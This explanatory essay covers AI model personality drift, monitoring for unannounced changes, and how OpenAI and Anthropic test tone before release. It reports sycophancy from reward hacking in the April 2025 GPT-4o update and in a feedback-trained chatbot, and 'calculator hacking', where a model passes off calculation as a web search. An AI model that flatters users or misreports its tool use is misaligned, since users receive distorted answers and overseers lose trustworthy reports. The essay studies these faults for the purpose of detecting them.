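Some model names in OpenAI's API are designed to switch to newer models over time. One is "chat-latest", which pointed to GPT-5.5 Instant when that model launched, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows*. In May 2026, OpenAI changed that model's style in both the API and ChatGPT. An insurer whose chatbot requested "chat-latest" would have got the new style without changing its code.

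Snapshots also let a supplier undo a change. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The snapshot was supposed to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring found that more of the model's content was being flagged. OpenAI didn't explain the connection, and the update may have included other changes, but the case suggests that an update meant to change style can also affect content.

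Model snapshots are eventually retired, sometimes at short notice. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT about four months after its launch, and conversations started with it continued on newer models. These dates don't apply to the API, where models often stay available longer. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said there were no API changes "at this time", so developers have more time but no end date to plan around.

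### Whether each training run gives a different personality

Roon, the OpenAI developer who says that personality shifts from one training run to the next, doubts that a supplier can bring back an old tone by repeating the training. The Decoder reports that he names reinforcement learning as one source of the randomness.

Another OpenAI engineer had reached nearly the opposite view. After training many models, he concluded that almost any large enough model, trained for long enough on the same dataset, "converges to the same point". On this view, the data determines a model's behaviour, and the other choices mainly affect how efficiently it learns. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the engineer without giving any measurements (Willison, 2024).

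The two claims may apply to different stages of training. In pre-training, every run learns from the same text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so two runs that start with the same prompts soon learn from different text. Suppose a model opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Of course". In the first batch of one run, the replies that begin with "Sure" happen to contain more correct answers. The reward applies to the whole reply, so training also makes "Sure" more likely. In another run, the same could happen with "Of course". These chance differences should mostly even out over many batches, but may not do so completely.

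An experiment on an older kind of model shows how both engineers could be right. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples differed between runs. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it doesn't, the scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

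The runs differed only where the training data didn't determine the answer. Training often leaves tone undetermined too, because a reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish "Sure" from "Of course". The experiment supports Roon's claim only indirectly, because it measured accuracy rather than tone, and BERT classifies text but doesn't hold conversations.

To test the claim on tone, a developer would train several models with different random seeds and compare many replies from each. Some difference between the averages would arise even if the models were identical, because each average comes from a limited sample. The two sources of variation add up:

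variance of the averages = s²_run + s²_reply / n,

where s_run is the true spread between runs, s_reply is the spread among one model's replies, and n is the number of replies from each model. Suppose reply lengths have a spread of 60 words and the developer collects 400 replies per model. Sampling alone then gives the averages a spread of 60 ÷ √400 = 3 words. If their actual spread is 5 words, the true spread between runs is √(25 − 9) = 4 words. Few customers would notice that, but the same test on pet phrases might find a larger difference.

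Even if Roon is right, a developer doesn't have to retrain a model to keep its personality, because it can save the finished weights and keep running them. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o through the API after removing it from ChatGPT, so the removal was a decision about what to offer in the app.

### ChatGPT since GPT-5

That decision followed a failed attempt to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within about 24 hours, according to Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology.

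TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026) ("ChatGPT judged 'too robotic'") says that users found GPT-5 both more robotic and more obsequious than GPT-4o. A developer can't fix both faults just by making the model warmer or cooler. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant to be "more conversational" in January 2026 and "more measured" in February, though a good model could be both.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. The protests made national news in the United States, and one user begged the company not to "kill the only model that still feels human". Such comments are good evidence that some people cared a great deal about the old tone, but not of how many users did, because those who preferred the new tone had little reason to protest.

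Users next complained that ChatGPT was too comforting. Some on Reddit said they felt infantilised when it told them to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling" after they had only asked for information. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026). On 3 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and announced on X that it "reduces the cringe". In its release notes, OpenAI described tone and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks".

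But GPT-5.3 Instant had its own irritating habit of ending replies with teasers. OpenAI corrected this on 16 March, 13 days after the model's launch. Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior AI editor, wrote the next day that he could already see the difference. Also on 16 March, Altman agreed with a post on X that called humanity ChatGPT's most distinctive quality, and said he felt this himself in the move from version 5.3 to 5.4.

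In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Barlow reports noticing in August that ChatGPT had begun to swear. He was discussing the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when ChatGPT used the f-word about a character's behaviour. He had written "God damn" earlier but nothing stronger. Colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he soon found two Reddit threads about it. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes from 14 August to the end of October don't mention swearing.

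Several people reported the same change within days, which suggests but doesn't prove that something had changed. ChatGPT may have been matching Barlow's language, and people who search for others with the same experience will usually find some. To find out, someone would have needed to send ChatGPT the same conversations before and after the suspected change and count the swear words.

The latest complaints concern the plan to combine ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. OpenAI has started testing the combined version with a limited group of Pro subscribers, according to Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026). Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions* reports that OpenAI hasn't said when everyone will get it. A related change, which will count both kinds of use towards one allowance, is due in December, and many reports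 mistakenly give that date for the merger.

Early testers complained that casual chats now filled up with offers of help and lists of options. One user blamed the model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which she called terrible for chatting. TechRadar found that testers could get closer to the old tone by choosing "Latest" in the list of models. This suggests that at least part of the change came from the model, or from instructions OpenAI attaches to it, rather than from the new interface.

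OpenAI published counts for one change in this period, the spread of words for creatures from one model to the next. Its notes on the other changes describe the new tone but give no figures, so outsiders can see what OpenAI intended but not how large the change was or whether it worked.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Outsiders can also measure a model themselves. In the best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and many people took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

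The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they added composite numbers, the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version called nearly everything composite, so neither was really testing the numbers. The study also reported that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly had fallen from 52 to 10 per cent. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the study's test counted those replies as failures even if the code was correct.

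The model's behaviour had changed, but the results didn't show that its ability had declined. The change in formatting would still have broken a program that expected plain code.

Later methods compare the text of replies, so they don't need questions with right answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether replies from a trusted model and from a commercial service that claims to run the same model differ more than chance would explain. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test detected altered models 77.4 per cent of the time in the median case. Of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

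An insurer could use the same idea to watch for changes in a model by saving a set of replies now and comparing later ones with it. The test would show whether the text had changed, but the insurer would need to count particular features to tell whether the tone had changed too.

The cost of testing depends mostly on how small a change the insurer wants to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of the chatbot's replies contain an emoji. If the share doubles to 20 per cent, comparing 200 replies from before the change with 200 from after would detect it about 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To detect a rise from 10 to 12 per cent equally often, the insurer would need about 3,800 replies in each set. At 200 tokens per reply and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each set would cost 40 cents in the first case and $7.60 in the second.

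The checks are rarely too expensive to run, but false alarms can be a problem. A weekly check with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would produce two or three a year for each feature the insurer tracks. The insurer should repeat the test with new replies before acting on an alarm.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

When the insurer's snapshot reaches its end date, its chatbot will have to use another model. The old system prompt may not suit the new model, because developers often add lines to correct one model's tendencies. If the old model was curt, the insurer may have written "Always express sympathy first." Given the same line, a warmer model might console someone who only wants to change their address.

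The insurer should start before the old model disappears, since nobody can collect replies from it afterwards. A careful move has four steps:

1. Save the old model's replies to several hundred real questions, with more than one reply to each.
2. Send the same questions to the new model with the system prompt unchanged. Any consistent difference then comes from the model or its default settings.
3. Take out the lines that were there to correct the old model, one at a time, and restore a line only if the replies get worse without it.
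4. Give the new version to a small share of customers first, and keep the old one ready in case of complaints.

The comparison in the second step is a regression test, which checks that what used to work still does. A program can check that replies have at most two sentences, avoid "Great question!" and contain no emoji. It shouldn't require the exact old wording, because good replies with new wording would fail. It should also run the replies through the insurer's own software to catch changes like GPT-4's new formatting marks.

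These checks find only the faults that someone thought to list. A test written before March 2026 might well have missed GPT-5.3 Instant's teasers. To look for unexpected habits, the insurer can count how many replies from the old and new models contain each word and examine the biggest increases.

Small samples make it hard to tell which words a new model really uses more often. Suppose "goblin" appears in 20 of the old replies and in 55 of an equal number of new ones. If both models were equally likely to use the word, a split at least this uneven would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of occurring. That is strong evidence if only one word is tested, but a program that compares 20,000 words could find one such split by luck. With ten times as many replies, and counts of 200 and 550, luck would no longer be a reasonable explanation. The insurer would still have to decide whether customers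 mind the change.

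## Testing tone before release

Before an insurer moves its chatbot to a new model, it can compare the new replies with the old ones. The laboratory that makes the model has a harder job, because it has to judge the model's tone when few people outside the company have used it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described a change of style that passed their tests but that they had to withdraw within days.

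### OpenAI's four checks

In May 2025, OpenAI described the checks that a new version of a ChatGPT model went through:

- *Offline evaluations.* The model answers fixed sets of prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- *Expert trials.* These are the "vibe checks" that experienced staff carry out.
- *Safety tests.* These mostly cover direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
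- *Small user experiments.* OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users and compares their thumbs up and down, their choices between two replies, and how much they use ChatGPT.

OpenAI described only the safety tests as able to block a launch. It also measured deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track progress.

Each check has different limits. Offline evaluations make versions easy to compare because each gets the same prompts, but they cover only the faults that someone chose to score. Experts may notice other faults but read few replies. An A/B test includes requests that no tester would have invented, but it measures whether users liked the replies without showing why.

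### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had several improvements ready for GPT-4o, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent information. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

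The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep them talking.

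OpenAI followed the A/B results and released the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. Users complained straight away. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

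The two accounts differ on what the expert testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, an office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became part of the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, some of OpenAI's staff had found the fault, and the company gave more weight to the numbers.

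The A/B test was badly suited to catching flattery because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for replies that users would like, then checked whether users liked its replies, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well both times. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first and later find them annoying, and a short experiment would record only the first reaction.

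A/B tests also compare a new version only with the current one, so if every update is slightly more flattering than the last, each comparison can look acceptable while the total change keeps growing. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, and described its replies as more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG partly because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it. Also testing each new version against one from a year ago would reveal the cumulative change.

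### How the weight of a reward changes the winner

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but invented scores show how small a change in them can reverse what training favours. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

candid: 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.7 − 0.3w

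flattering: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The candid and flattering replies score equally when 0.7w = 0.2, where w is the weight given to user approval, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 29 per cent. At 28 per cent, the candid reply leads by 0.616 to 0.612. At 30 per cent, it trails by 0.61 to 0.62. This small adjustment reverses which reply training favours, and the effect is repeated over many rounds, so the tone may change more than the developer expects.

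Changes that pass testing separately can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose one change gives user approval 20 per cent of the weight, and another adds a signal with 15 per cent that scores the candid and flattering replies just as users do. With either change alone, the candid reply scores comfortably higher. With both, approval effectively has 35 per cent of the weight, and the flattering reply scores 0.64 against about 0.60 for the candid one.

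*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on a prediction of whether users would give a reply a "love" reaction. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the baseline model to 2 per cent in a moderately trained version and 2.8 per cent in an aggressively trained one. In one example, the user typed "ok" and the model answered "Bye!" Users tended to leave a love reaction at the end of a conversation, so the reward favoured goodbyes.

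The researchers suggest rewarding predicted love only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, rather than adding the two scores. In the example above, a minimum of 0.6 on the main signal would rule out the flattering reply however much users liked it. This works only if the main signal gives flattery a low score, and it wouldn't help with a habit that the signal doesn't penalise, such as overusing a word in an otherwise excellent answer.

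### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic had trouble with a style instruction rather than a reward. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, Claude edits software by making "tool calls", such as requests to open a file or run a test. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was wordier than the model before it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, unless the task needed more detail, final replies to 100 words.

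Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks, saw no drop in its evaluation scores, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it then tested the effect of removing lines from the prompt, as xAI had done to find the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts. These tests used a broader set of evaluations, and on one of them the length limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 per cent. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

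Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. In a broad set of evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance, but two models are less likely to show the same drop by chance. Anthropic also didn't explain how a limit on length made the code worse. The short notes between tool calls may help the model, since everything it writes becomes part of the text it continues from. The limit applied to those notes even on difficult tasks.

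A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of coding tasks without the limit and 67 per cent with it. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for false alarms, an evaluation of 500 tasks would detect the difference less than one time in five. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,800 tasks. Comparing the two versions task by task on the same tasks can reduce this number, because some of the variation comes from how hard each task is.

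Line-removal tests can also miss effects that depend on several lines. Anthropic said the length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing one may make little difference because the other still keeps replies short, so a developer would have to remove both to see their effect. A 20-line prompt has 190 pairs to test, compared with 20 single lines.

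The complaints had started well before the length limit, and two earlier changes explained the first ones. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default, then reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the model forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline in quality, and at first they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Unrelated experiments in the versions staff used also hid the bug.

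InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first to editing straight away, and that it reasoned less deeply. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, but it is hard to tell from records of ordinary use which change caused which symptom, since the shorter reasoning and the bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. A line-removal test can isolate the effect of one instruction because everything else stays the same.

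### Why rare habits escape

A habit can irritate users even if it appears in very few replies, because people who use a chatbot every day will eventually see it several times. Suppose a word appears in 2 of every 1,000 replies from the old model and 5.5 of every 1,000 from the new one, a rise of 175 per cent. The use of "goblin" rose by the same percentage after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. An expert who reads 200 replies from the new model has about a one in three chance of not seeing the word.

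The number of replies needed from each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.002 and 0.0055, n is about 4,800. On average, the word would appear about 10 times in the old set and 26 times in the new one.

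That calculation assumes the developer already suspects the word. Searching 20,000 words while keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5 per cent requires a much stricter threshold for each word. The 1.96 becomes about 4.7, and the developer needs roughly 19,000 replies from each version.

An insurer could generate this many replies automatically but couldn't have people read them all. OpenAI gets far more replies from an A/B test, even one limited to a small share of ChatGPT's users, so its tests could have detected many rare habits if someone had counted words. The measures it listed in 2025 were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. A user who sees one mention of a goblin in a good answer has little reason to rate it lower, prefer another answer or use ChatGPT less.

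To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that the old model never had, a tester needs about 3 ÷ p replies, where p is the share of replies that have the fault. A fault that appears in 1 reply per 1,000 would need about 3,000 replies. Someone then has to recognise it as a fault, which is harder when a single example looks harmless or even charming.

### What the companies promised

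Both companies published a list of changes to their procedures:

| Stage | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Better evaluations and A/B tests, including a test for sycophancy; more checks against the Model Spec | A broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt; more line-removal tests |
| Human testing | More weight for expert trials | More staff on the exact version that the public uses |
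| Decision to release | Personality can block a launch, even if the A/B results are good | Changes meant for one model apply only to that model; prompt changes become easier to review |
| Release | Volunteers sometimes try a version early | Waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce ability |
| Announcements | Even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Fuller explanations of product decisions on X and GitHub |

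OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), it measured how models responded to a fixed set of messages that might draw out flattery. Lower scores were better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

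The offline score fell by 64 per cent, so in this case the test before release predicted the change in real use well. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the score misses some kind of flattery, training doesn't penalize it, and a test based on a similar score wouldn't reveal it either. Ratings from people who had no part in designing the score would be a stronger check.

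OpenAI continued to add tests, and its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluations of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, among other things. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that it said reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives its expert testers more weight. The system card reports sycophancy scores but no score that would have stopped the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A developer with that goal will find it hard to reject a version that, like HH, brings people back more often.

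The new procedures did not stop other habits from reaching users, including the creature metaphors and, in GPT-5.3 Instant, the teasers at the end of replies. The sycophancy test was checking for something else, so these failures don't show that it was useless. They suggest that OpenAI became better at catching faults it had already identified than at noticing new ones. OpenAI gave no figures on what the auditing tools from its creature-word investigation can catch.

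Anthropic hasn't published results showing whether its new controls work. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user claimed that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which isn't in the line Anthropic said it removed, so both accounts could be true. The user also wrote a program to counteract the instructions and reported better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the program changed several things at once, and the better results are one person's impression.

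A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches, but only if the developer watches for the right signs. OpenAI's A/B test was already a release to a small group, and that group liked HH. If OpenAI had extended the update to 1 per cent of users, then 10, while watching the same measures, the results would probably still have favoured continuing. A gradual rollout would be more useful if people who could stop it read a sample of replies at each stage.

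### Replaying real conversations

Offline evaluations depend on someone choosing the prompts. OpenAI has also begun giving new models real conversations from its existing service, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after a user's message.
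2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Settle on a way of scoring each kind, and use its rate in the sample as a forecast.
5. After the release, score real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. They expressed the error of a forecast as a ratio,

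error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast),

so a forecast of either 15 or 6.67 cases for an actual 10 has an error of 1.5. That was also the median error, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Some errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also tested GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors, which is encouraging because OpenAI can improve it.

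Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's older practice of testing models on difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Both methods made predictions in 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7, which is close to chance.

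The assumption that rates would not change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but no more accurate overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out.

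The 20 misbehaviours were prohibited content and misaligned actions, not matters of tone. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model in use, and some features of style should be easier to forecast because a program can count words or emoji without judging them. If the typical error, a factor of 1.5, applied to the goblin example, a real rise to 2.75 times the old rate would be forecast as a rise to between 1.8 and 4.1 times. OpenAI would have had a warning if someone had counted the word.

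The automated audit is meant to find faults that nobody has listed. When the researchers applied it to GPT-5.1 after the fact, it found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT's traffic over that period. One success with a fairly common fault is weak evidence of how many others the audit would miss. Because the audit searched for misalignment, it might also have missed a harmless metaphor. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

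An insurer that replays its customers' messages through a new model should also have the old model answer them again, because the test set-up may itself change the length or tone of the answers. Researchers without access to private conversations can use public ones. OpenAI's average error was 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, compared with 1.75 with its own recent data.

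The method replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it can't show how people respond to a new tone. For example, if a model ends its replies with teasers, customers may ask more follow-up questions, which the old records won't contain. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating several replies in a row, but those experiments looked at misbehaviour rather than tone.

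### Difficult and longer conversations

Anthropic also uses real conversations, but picks ones that went badly. To test the models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, it found conversations about personal guidance in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through Anthropic's feedback button. Anthropic then had the new models continue them from partway through. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a similar test of whether Claude can correct course once a conversation has become worrying.

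Such tests are good for checking whether a known weakness remains, but they can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a model gives a flattering reply 30 per cent of the time in a certain kind of conversation. If the developer collects only the conversations with flattering replies and runs the same model on them again, the rate will fall from 100 per cent to about 30, although the model hasn't changed. Developers should therefore compare a new model with a fresh run of the old one rather than with its saved replies.

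An overall average can hide a problem too. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude would push back, keep its position when challenged, praise ideas only as much as they deserved and speak frankly. An insurer's chatbot could likewise sound right on average but wrong to nearly everyone who reports a death, so the insurer should score each subject separately.

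Testing longer conversations catches faults that don't show in a single reply. In Anthropic's tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of cases, up from 56 per cent for Opus 4.1. The company thinks this is partly because newer models are better at acknowledging a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them, which depends as much on tone as on content.

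In November 2026, Anthropic published further advice on testing, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and react to each reply, and failing the tested model if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate. Under this strict standard, if each reply independently has a 2 per cent chance of being inappropriate, about a third of 20-reply conversations will fail. Developers should therefore compare failure rates only between conversations of similar length.

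Anthropic also warns that model judges may favour longer responses, or models from the same company. A bias towards length could skew a test of a length limit like the one in Claude Code, because the judge might mark down shorter replies even when they left nothing out. Before relying on a judge, a developer could give it pairs of replies that people consider equally good but that differ in length, and see whether it keeps choosing the longer one.
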